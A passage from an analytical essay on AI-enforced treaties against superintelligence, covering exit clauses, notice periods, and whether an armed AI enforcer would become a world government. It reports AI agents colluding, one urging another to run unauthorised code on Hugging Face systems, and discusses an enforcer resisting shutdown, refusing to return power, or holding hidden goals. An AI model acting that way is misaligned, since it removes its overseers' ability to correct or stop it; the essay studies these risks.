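The essay also gives a reason to worry less about small errors. A system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction may not need to handle every borderline case as its creators would have wanted, as long as it stops all the flagrant uses and rarely interferes with normal activity. Similarly, a treaty enforcer might be good enough if it stopped every run at ten times the treaty's limit but sometimes misjudged research projects. This reasoning doesn't cover an enforcer with a hidden loyalty to one state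 or goals of its own, because the same methods would protect those too. If such an enforcer also had permanent military dominance, nobody could correct it later.

The authors think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to prevent. But they assume that people will first learn to give an AI system the goals they intend, which they say is still an unsolved problem.

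Majority votes also depend on the copies judging separately. In the July incident, OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. If voting copies could communicate, one faulty copy might similarly influence the rest. About 58% of the agents that used the shared message board joined the attack, which would have been a majority in a vote among them. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, so the figure is weak evidence of how a random sample of copies would have voted.

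A treaty could still use resets and votes between authorised corrections to guard the approved version of the enforcer against unapproved changes. When enough keyholders signed a correction, the corrected version would become the approved one, and the old copies would have no vote on the correction.

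## Withdrawal and expiry

A government may want to leave the treaty because it cannot get a faulty enforcer corrected, or because it has decided to build what the treaty forbids. An exit clause has to let the first kind of government leave without helping the second, and other states may not be able to tell them apart until it is too late.

### Why states want a way out

Governments sign treaties without knowing how they will turn out, so a right to leave works like insurance. Helfer (2005) argues in *Exiting Treaties* that this right persuades more states to join and may let them promise more. But a state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to spend money on compliance, and any member can threaten to leave to get its way. The United States pressured the International Labour Organization and UNESCO by withdrawing and ending its funding, and rejoined once they had changed. A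 great power whose departure would end an AI-enforced treaty could put similar pressure on the people who maintain the system.

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about one for every 21 of the 32,021 ratifications. They were concentrated in a few agreements, since states had left only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5%). The count excludes treaties between two states, which states leave more often and which end when either one leaves. The example treaty is open to every country, but it depends so heavily on the United States and China that it would probably also end if either left.

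Most exit clauses let a state leave without giving a reason. Arms control treaties usually require one, typically that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised the state's supreme interests, but the state itself decides whether they have.

Forbidding exit has not worked well either. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The UN Charter has no exit clause, but Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and returned the next year.

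Leaving an agreement can still harm the state that leaves. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations*, using data on treaties registered with the UN, that the remaining members later ratify fewer agreements with that state. A government that expected superintelligence to give it military dominance might not care about this.

### Why a fixed term can help

States can also agree in advance on an end date for the treaty. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that most of 234 randomly chosen agreements had a fixed term. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) puts the share at just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80% for economic ones.

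Koremenos argues that when the future is very uncertain, a short-term promise can be more credible than a permanent one, because states have less reason to break it before it ends. The 1962 coffee agreement divided exports among producers. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing quickly and wanted flexibility. A fixed term settled the dispute, and the members renegotiated the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By the 1983 agreement, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

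Fixed terms also seem to make agreements easier to reach. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. That may be partly because states choose permanent terms for harder subjects.

The coffee example is encouraging for a treaty between powers growing at different rates, but a bad year for coffee exports does not threaten a country's survival. In the invented example of states A and B, B was about to become much stronger. A one-year treaty would only postpone the difficult negotiation until B was strong enough to concede very little. A would foresee this and might still attack.

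### How states have left arms control treaties

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Three months, with a statement of the extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Six months | The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and left on 2 August |
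| New START | Three months, or none if the treaty expires | Neither side withdrew, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Landmine convention | Six months, with a full explanation | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026 |

North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal under Article X of the NPT in March 1993, but suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. By then it had already removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, so the notice period gave other governments no chance to check what it was doing. The other parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

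The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, saying that Russia had built a missile the treaty banned. It suspended its obligations when it gave notice instead of complying for the six-month notice period. Russia denied the violation and also suspended the treaty. A state that believes its rival is cheating is unlikely to keep complying for the whole notice period.

New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. As Wasil and colleagues describe, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Because the treaty expired at the end of its term, neither government had to take responsibility for withdrawing.

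The five countries that left the landmine convention all border Russia, which never joined it. They followed the withdrawal procedure and cited the Russian threat as their reason. Ukraine could not do the same, because the convention keeps a state at war bound until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for. An AI treaty could face the same pressure if a country outside it became dangerous.

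### The example treaty's terms

The example treaty has no end date. A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months, the departing state must satisfy the other parties that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to places abroad that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them.

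Even then, the other parties may use force against the former member if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with exit terms this demanding. They point out that the UN sanctioned North Korea for its 2006 nuclear test even though it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT, but that the sanctions failed to stop its nuclear programme.

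Under these terms, the ban still applies to a state that has left the treaty. These are probably the only kind of terms that fit the treaty's purpose, since superintelligence would be just as dangerous if a former member built it. But a state that wanted to build superintelligence would lose its chips if it followed the withdrawal procedure, so it would do better to keep them and break the treaty. Helfer warns that very strict exit rules can lead to this result or keep states from joining.

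The parties can also end the ban together. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems and there are strong controls on misuse. Since amendments need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, either founder could keep the ban in force indefinitely by denying that these conditions had been met.

### What to tell an armed enforcer

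Governments have left the status of North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unresolved for more than twenty years. An enforcer with its own weapons would have to determine whether North Korea was still bound by the treaty before deciding whether to act.

If a treaty lets a party leave lawfully and frees it from all obligations, the party can leave first and then do what the treaty prohibits without a penalty. In an earlier example, a penalty above 233 was enough to deter a violation worth 100 when the chance of punishment was 30%. But a government that wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP can give notice, wait and then start the run with no penalty. It loses only the time spent waiting and the benefits of membership.

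If the treaty makes leaving unlawful, one government's signature binds all its successors. Parliaments have always been able to break a treaty that an earlier parliament approved, and accept the consequences. An armed enforcer could take away that option. The state would then also have no remedy left if the enforcer had a fault that the other keyholders refused to repair.

The example treaty's compromise would not fully solve this problem for an armed enforcer. A state could resign, lose its vote and its access to the monitoring data, and remain subject to the same weapons. It might reasonably conclude that it had given up its influence over the enforcer without gaining any freedom.

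If the enforcer has to accept whatever a departing state declares under the "extraordinary events" clause, the clause restricts nothing. If the enforcer can reject the declaration, it decides whether a state may leave the enforcer's own authority, even when the state's reason for leaving is that the enforcer is biased. A panel of people would be a better judge, though the departing state might not trust the panel either.

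Under the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty does not excuse violations committed before the exit. A state that carried out a forbidden run in March and gave notice in April would still be liable for it. The treaty could therefore require the enforcer to finish every case about conduct before the exit date.

### Notice periods and breakout time

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the standard argument that a long notice period makes sudden opportunism less likely. How well this would work for AI depends on the breakout time and on whether the departing state complies until it leaves. The table shows how long the other parties would have between the notice and the breakout.

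| Notice period | Breakout time | Warning if the state complies until it leaves | Warning if it starts secretly on the day it gives notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 14 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |

Suppose the other parties need six months to respond, for example by agreeing on sanctions or restarting their own research. If the notice period is three months and breakout takes two, they would be too late even if the withdrawing state complied until its membership ended. A state that started cheating when it gave notice could finish a month before then.

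A longer notice period helps only if the state keeps complying until it ends. The sensors and inspectors would therefore have to stay until the final day, and the treaty should treat their early removal as a violation. States can also prepare before they give notice, by building data centres and training engineers for permitted work, which shortens the time they would need to exceed the treaty's limits.

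The breakout time may shrink during the notice period too. Suppose a state would need eight months to build a dangerous model with its present chips and methods. If the computation needed kept falling by two-thirds a year, the work would take about 2.7 months after a year's notice, and the total warning would be 14.7 months instead of 20. The ban on research into better training methods should slow this trend, but a state that planned to leave would have a reason to pursue that research in secret.

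A year is also a long time for an innocent state to wait. If China discovered that the United States was running a secret project, and the capability of AI systems doubled every four months, the American system could become eight times as capable by the time China was free to respond. International law already lets a state suspend a treaty when another party has seriously violated it. An AI treaty could shorten the notice period to 30 days once the enforcer found that a rival had broken the rules. But a false finding could then start a race, because it would release the accuser from the limits within a month.

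Removing a state's chips before it leaves is a more promising way to give the other states time. Scher and colleagues think that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough of them. A single departing state could probably do it faster, because other countries would still have chips it could smuggle in.

### What the departing party leaves behind

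The host controls the buildings, so it can remove meters and cameras whenever it is willing to face the consequences. Satellites would still show large construction projects, but not what the chips were computing.

**Locked chips.** If chips need licences from several governments to run, the remaining governments can withhold approval when a state leaves. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a state with 100,000 locked chips would lose the use of about $3 billion of hardware, along with any hospital or banking services that depended on it. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Their draft requires none of these measures. All of them would discourage withdrawal, but either country could also use the shutdown switches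 as a weapon in a crisis unrelated to AI.

Inspectors would remember what they had learned about a state after it withdrew, whatever the agreement said. The parties could delete the state's records, except those needed to prove earlier violations, which they could keep sealed under shared-key control until the remaining cases ended. The departing state would know the enforcer's tests and thresholds, and might have a copy of its weights, which it could use to practise avoiding detection. The remaining parties would probably have to change the enforcer soon afterwards.

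When a party withdraws, an armed enforcer has to return its contribution or keep it. In the earlier example, two states each had 100 units of infrastructure and had handed 30 to treaty-bound AI. A state that left with its 30 units would have 100 against a combined 100 for the other state and the enforcer. If the enforcer kept them, the departing state would have 70 against 130. If both states had handed over everything, a departing state would have nothing unless the enforcer chose to return it. The right to leave therefore weakens as the enforcer grows stronger, even if the treaty's wording never changes.

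### Four ways to design the exit

| Design | How it works | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause with renewal by vote | The treaty ends on a set date unless enough parties renew it | The rising power, and any party that wants the treaty to end without taking the blame |
| Powers that expire before duties | The enforcer loses its power to punish, but the limits on training remain | Great powers that can protect their interests without an enforcer |
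| Staged return of control | Parties get back their chips and weapons in steps | The remaining parties during the process, and the stronger state at the end |
| Exit after a clean inspection | A state may leave only when inspectors find no violation | The remaining parties, and whoever controls the inspection |

The effect of a sunset clause depends heavily on what happens if the vote to renew the agreement fails. The NPT required its parties to meet after 25 years and decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period, and in 1995 they made it permanent. New START expired. It would be dangerous for all the limits in a ban on superintelligence to end on a set date, because each state would have a reason to prepare for their end and to suspect its rivals of doing the same.

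Letting the enforcer's powers expire while the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP continues indefinitely avoids that deadline. Penalties and monitoring could lapse on different dates. Once both had lapsed, governments would have to detect and punish violations themselves, as they do now. Small states would lose the most, because they have few satellites and little ability to punish a great power. This design would also give the enforcer's builders a trial period and make the agreement less risky for the parties to accept.

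Staged return suits an agreement between two powers, which would end when either left. In the infrastructure example, the enforcer could return ten units to each side at a time. After the first step, each side would have 80 and the enforcer would have 40. If the departing state attacked then, it would face 120 units, the other state's 80 and the enforcer's 40. It would match the opposing force only after the last step, when each side had its original 100. But if one state had started with five times as much as the other, the stronger state would regain its full advantage. An armed enforcer could also refuse to hand back its power, just as it could ignore an expired mandate.

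Requiring a clean inspection before withdrawal could prevent a compliant state from leaving. If an enforcer had a 1% false alarm rate and a state had 5,000 compliant sites, the chance that none would raise an alarm would be less than one in a billion billion. The treaty would have to define "clean" as having no violation confirmed by people, and set a deadline for the inspectors. A state that could leave automatically at the deadline might obstruct the inspectors until then. Without automatic exit, a rival with influence over the inspectors could keep the state in the treaty by stalling the inspection.

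## Whether the enforcer becomes a world government

The strongest kind of AI enforcer could prevent a state from leaving its authority or getting its weapons back, which until now only a conqueror or a government could do. Supporters tend to describe AI enforcers as referees, but whether the strongest kind would be a government depends on how "government" is defined.

### Tests of government

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a society. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) applies this definition to the whole world. Several armies can together hold a monopoly if everyone who controls organised force acts as one team. Legitimacy means that the people subject to this force accept it as right, so an armed gang that rules by fear alone is not a state.

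Governments usually also make rules, collect taxes, and hold authority that can extend to almost any subject.

*What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world government is one kind of singleton, but a superintelligent machine could be another. The definition concerns what the agency can do, so an enforcer could be a singleton even if it never collected taxes.

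The table applies these tests to the four designs. It splits the armed enforcer into two cases because the answer depends on how strong the enforcer is.

| Design | Monopoly of legitimate force | Makes rules | Taxes | General scope | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following agents | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI inspector | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI judge | No, because states carry out its penalties | Partly, when it interprets a vague clause | No | No | No |
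| Armed enforcer weaker than the parties combined | No, because the parties together could overrule it | Partly, as a judge does | Only if it can seize what it needs | No | No |
| Armed enforcer stronger than the parties combined | Yes, if people accept its authority | It could | It could | It could | Yes, if no outside power can challenge it |

Taxation matters because an enforcer needs electricity, chips and spare parts. If the parties supply these, they can stop, but an enforcer that can take them effectively has the power to tax.

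The line falls between the last two rows. An enforcer that crossed it would still be a world state even if its job were narrow, because Wendt's world state needs binding authority only over organised violence. Such a state could leave culture, economic policy and local politics to its members, subcontract enforcement to national armies, and have no single ruler.

### How strong is too strong

The argument that an effective enforcer must become a world government starts from the strength of the states it has to control. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* argues that a world government without a monopoly of war-making weapons could not force nuclear powers to obey it, so it would eventually fight one of them or collapse. Similarly, an AI enforcer that closed an American data centre by force would have to withstand the American response. An enforcer strong enough to do that could also dictate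 American trade policy, and although the treaty would forbid this, nobody would be strong enough to stop it.

The earlier infrastructure example, in which two states start with 100 units each, shows where this happens if both give the enforcer the same amount.

| Each state hands over | Each state keeps | The enforcer has | Whom the enforcer can defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 40 | Neither state alone, but either one with the other's help |
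| 40 | 60 | 80 | Either state alone, but not both together |
| 60 | 40 | 120 | Both states together |

The enforcer becomes stronger than either state when the two have handed over more than a third of their infrastructure, and stronger than both together when they have handed over more than half. Below a third, it can still make the difference against a violator if the other state fights alongside the enforcer. So an enforcer could, in principle, restrain either great power without being able to rule both.

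It is much harder to keep an enforcer strong enough to defeat either state with the other's help, but too weak to defeat both together, when the states are unequal. Suppose one state starts with 500 units of military strength and the other with 100, and both transfer the same share to the enforcer. The enforcer can defeat the weaker state alone once that share exceeds about 14%, but it can defeat the stronger state with the weaker one's help only once the share exceeds 40%. Above 50%, it can defeat both together. The parties would therefore have to stop between 40% and 50%. While the share rose from 14% to 40%, the weaker state would spend a long time exposed to an enforcer that could defeat it but could not yet protect it from the stronger state.

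Having more force than a state does not always make it possible to compel that state, especially if it has nuclear weapons. In the past, a group that became dominant could create a state by subduing its neighbours. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016) that nuclear weapons have blocked this route, because they make it easier for states to destroy one another but harder to conquer one another. An enforcer with more infrastructure than a great power might therefore still be unable to compel it, unless that power had given up its nuclear weapons or the enforcer could reliably disable them.

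### A government that could last for millions of years

Human governments eventually fall, so people living under a bad one can hope to outlast it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution run by AI might never fall. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

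The argument is that a world institution relying on AI could avoid the ways in which states have fallen. It would have no foreign rivals, such as the armies that ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. An AI system can keep running from copies stored in many places, so the institution need not change course as regimes do when a dictator dies and a successor takes over. AI systems that shared the institution's goals would not refuse to defend it, as soldiers and police sometimes do. New technology can shift power to people with different values, but a sufficiently dominant institution could stop them from catching up.

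The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.
- Its builders can give it the goals they intend, and those goals stay stable.
- The institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance.
- Its goals lead it to try to keep that dominance.

A treaty enforcer might not satisfy the last two conditions. If it controlled weapons but relied on the parties for chips and power, it would lack economic dominance. If its builders reliably trained it to accept an expiry date, it would not try to survive past that date. But an enforcer with the permanent goal of preventing superintelligence would have a reason to protect itself, since it could not pursue that goal after the parties shut it down.

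*AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme form of control in which a separate AI system watches each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people around the clock at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. According to the essay, computing will probably become much cheaper and the world much richer, and such complete surveillance would be unnecessary anyway. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling space beyond its reach.

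These are claims about what would be possible, not predictions. The paper's most confident claim is about millions of years on Earth, because an institution willing to halt technological progress would face few surprises. It puts the probability that a trillion-year society is feasible at 20% or more. Under the paper's account, an institution could also prevent revolutions and still let people change its policies by voting. Nobody can test claims about such long periods, but even an enforcer that lasted only two centuries would outlive everyone who agreed to it.

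### How small agreements might grow

Some supporters of an armed enforcer expect the parties to reach this point gradually. Rivals might first trust AI to enforce a limit on one kind of weapon and, if that worked, extend the arrangement to others. Supporters argue that once any acceptable agreement existed, every party would rather remove its hard power from the competition forever than leave the balance open to a future challenge. They think this could happen very fast by the standards of human diplomacy. Where the process would stop is less clear, since the parties might also want to settle questions about culture or the spread of ideas.

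Each step could also reduce the resources needed for the next. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might at first invest in only enough stability to last a few decades. After the initial investment, such as setting up central enforcement of international agreements, it could extend its life with few extra resources.

Supporters do not assume that the result would be good. A permanent settlement would reflect the distribution of power when the parties agreed to it. In the example of states A and B, A could insist on at least 62 of the 120 at stake only because it could attack before B grew stronger. If a deal like this permanently divided the world's resources, A's descendants would always benefit from a military advantage that A was about to lose. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders instead of to their countries, those leaders could divide the world among themselves.

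European integration gives the growth argument some support. In 1951 six countries agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority. This eventually grew into the European Union, which Wendt thinks is not far from meeting the requirements for a regional state. But this took decades, the members kept their armies, and Britain was able to leave in 2020. Arms control agreements have often ended instead of growing, as when New START expired without a successor. Supporters could reply that none of these agreements had an enforcer that could hold great powers to them, so we can learn little from them about what would happen if one did.

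### Narrow mandates and divided power

A treaty could limit the enforcer to one task, such as stopping training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and let only governments make new rules. Bostrom says even a singleton could be a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost invisible in daily life. He warns against assuming that it would expand its powers as human bureaucracies often do.

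A narrow mandate may still have broad effects if it covers a technology that everyone uses. If hospitals, banks and armies all ran on advanced chips, the power to inspect and stop those chips would affect them all, without any change to the treaty.

The enforcer also needs an outside reason to keep to its mandate. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, uses constitutional history to argue that power must be divided and that limits on it must be self-enforcing, meaning that the powerful lose more by breaking them than by keeping them. After the revolution of 1688, for example, English monarchs needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of loans, and they could expect to lose the throne if they ignored it. The essay criticises AI companies for publishing principles that they write, interpret and can change themselves. Having treaty parties write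 the enforcer's mandate would be an improvement, but if the enforcer were stronger than all of them, it would have no outside reason to keep to the mandate, and the parties would be relying entirely on its training.

The essay's example of a good ruler without a constitution is Frederick the Great, whose reforms had no structure to preserve them after his death. An AI enforcer would avoid that problem through stable copies, but if its values were wrong, its subjects could not wait for a better successor.

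Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, so a ruler over all states would replace one danger with another. He would divide the power instead. In his view, a world government does not have to be a world state. States could leave anarchy by accepting increasingly binding mutual restraints while reducing their nuclear forces and making them slower to use.

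One restraint he has considered is to give a global agency part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons, which it would release only under agreed conditions. States would need the agency's part to launch their weapons, but the agency could not launch them itself. An AI enforcer could similarly hold part of the key to large clusters of chips, which would let it block a forbidden run but not carry one out. It could not block runs on a hidden cluster that needed no key.

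Craig thinks that restraints of this kind are too weak and that rivals would not accept them. In 1946 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating insufficient, and Stalin did not want Western officials to run the agency in charge of atomic weapons. Craig expects countries such as Russia and China to reject Deudney's system today because it would amount to American dominance, and to reject a full world state if a rival dominated it. A neutral AI enforcer could ease objections about who is in charge, if governments believed it was neutral, but it would not satisfy a government that insisted on near-certainty that its rivals would not cheat.

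Multi-sovereign deterrence is a proposal to divide power over AI among many states. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few monitored sites and control access to them. The member states would hold collective off-switches that a minority of them, perhaps 30%, could use. As a last resort, a state could attack the sites with conventional missiles, so the body would choose sites far from cities.

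In a body of 50 members, any 15 could shut down a dangerous project, so its defenders would need 36 members to refuse. This makes it hard for a majority to protect the project or for the body to seize power. But any 15 members could also stop a harmless project, including one that a poorer country depended on. The proposal avoids a monopoly of force but increases the body's authority in other ways. The body would decide how many chips each country could use and for what purposes, so it would make far more rules than an enforcer that only checked a training limit.

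As with shutdown keys, any group of states strong enough to keep the enforcer from becoming a government could also stop it from punishing a violation. Dividing power works best if the members rarely all want to cheat at once. The worst case is that the United States and China, which might hold most of the world's hard power between them, both decide they would be better off without the treaty.

### Whether a world state is inevitable

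Wendt thinks that two pressures will produce a world state whether or not anyone designs one. Arms races make war more destructive, so small political units become less able to protect their people. Individuals and states also struggle for recognition as equals, and he thinks this struggle will continue until great powers have to answer for their violence. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 years, but his argument does not depend on the date.

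Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 when he was writing, as evidence of a long trend towards fewer of them. But the number of states rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent, and a trend towards fewer states need not continue until only one is left.

Wendt concedes that dangerous weapons alone would not be enough to produce a world government. Nuclear powers can deter each other, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Even if every state would gain from a common authority, each may distrust the others too much to help create it. An AI enforcer that rivals trusted would address that distrust, which makes Wendt's conclusion more plausible but does not make a world government inevitable. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects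 that very little apart from death lies beyond human choice.

Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning against a world state in the 1790s. He wrote that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that collapses into anarchy. Pauline Kleingeld, who discusses the passage in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), thinks that Kant opposed only a world state created by force. If she is right, his objection would not apply to an enforcer that every state freely accepted. *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state* replies that violent origins cannot be what makes a state despotic, since Kant accepted that civil society usually began with violence.

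Kant's mechanism, in which laws lose force over long distances, may not apply to an AI enforcer. They do so partly because distant officials neglect or misuse them, but identical copies of an AI system could apply the same rule everywhere. This would remove one cause of despotism, but it would also prevent the collapse that would otherwise end it.

Bostrom argues that a bad singleton would be harder to correct than a bad national government because it would have no neighbours. Today, people can leave a badly governed country, its neighbours can intervene, and more successful countries can overtake it or give its reformers a model to copy. According to Craig, Deudney also fears a world state, because governments as well as wars have killed great numbers of people, and nobody could flee a world state that turned on its citizens. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that a singleton will probably form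 eventually, and that a good one could prevent arms races that might otherwise destroy humanity.

Trying to create a world government could also do more harm than the government would do good, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces to Rousseau. The objection would apply to an AI enforcer if a state that expected to lose its independence attacked before the enforcer was ready.

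### Who consents

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not bind a state that has not agreed to it. But a ban on superintelligence would fail if any country outside the treaty could build it, so an enforcer with its own weapons would probably have to act against those countries too. For example, it could attack an Indian data centre even if India had never signed the treaty or helped build the enforcer.

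In Weber's terms, an enforcer that ruled outsiders only by force would have a monopoly of force without legitimacy. It would be closer to an empire than to a world state, but it could still be a singleton. Offering outsiders membership on equal terms would add some legitimacy, though outsiders who accepted under threat of attack would not have chosen freely.

The citizens of the founding states may not have consented either. A treaty between the United States and China would cover about a fifth of the world's population but need the agreement of only two governments, and China does not hold competitive national elections. If the enforcer did not allow withdrawal, voters could not undo the agreement by electing new leaders.

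An agreement that lasted a million years would govern about 40,000 generations, and only the first would have had a chance to reject it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests building institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting. For a treaty, that could mean a vote in every country once a generation on whether to keep the enforcer. The enforcer would have to accept the result even if it predicted that the voters' choice would lead to a disaster it was built to prevent.

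### Without weapons

An inspector or judge without weapons could not defeat a great power, put down a revolution or keep its authority once governments stopped obeying. The danger of an inescapable tyranny therefore depends on the enforcer having hard power, as do the million-year claim and the prediction that states would give up their forces forever.

The objections about rule-making and consent apply to unarmed enforcers too. An AI judge that decided what "materially advance" meant would be making law for people who had never voted on it, and its findings could lead to sanctions that harmed countries outside the treaty. Its role could grow, since governments that trusted it with training limits might later send it disputes about trade or borders. But governments would have to agree to each extension, and they could still refuse to carry out its rulings.

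Digital licences for chips blur the distinction between an enforcer and a world government. An enforcer that can switch off a country's chips has little power over its government if the chips only train experimental models. If they also run the electricity grid and the army, the enforcer could compel that government without weapons of its own. The parties could keep essential services on chips that the enforcer cannot switch off, but a state could then use those chips for a forbidden training run.
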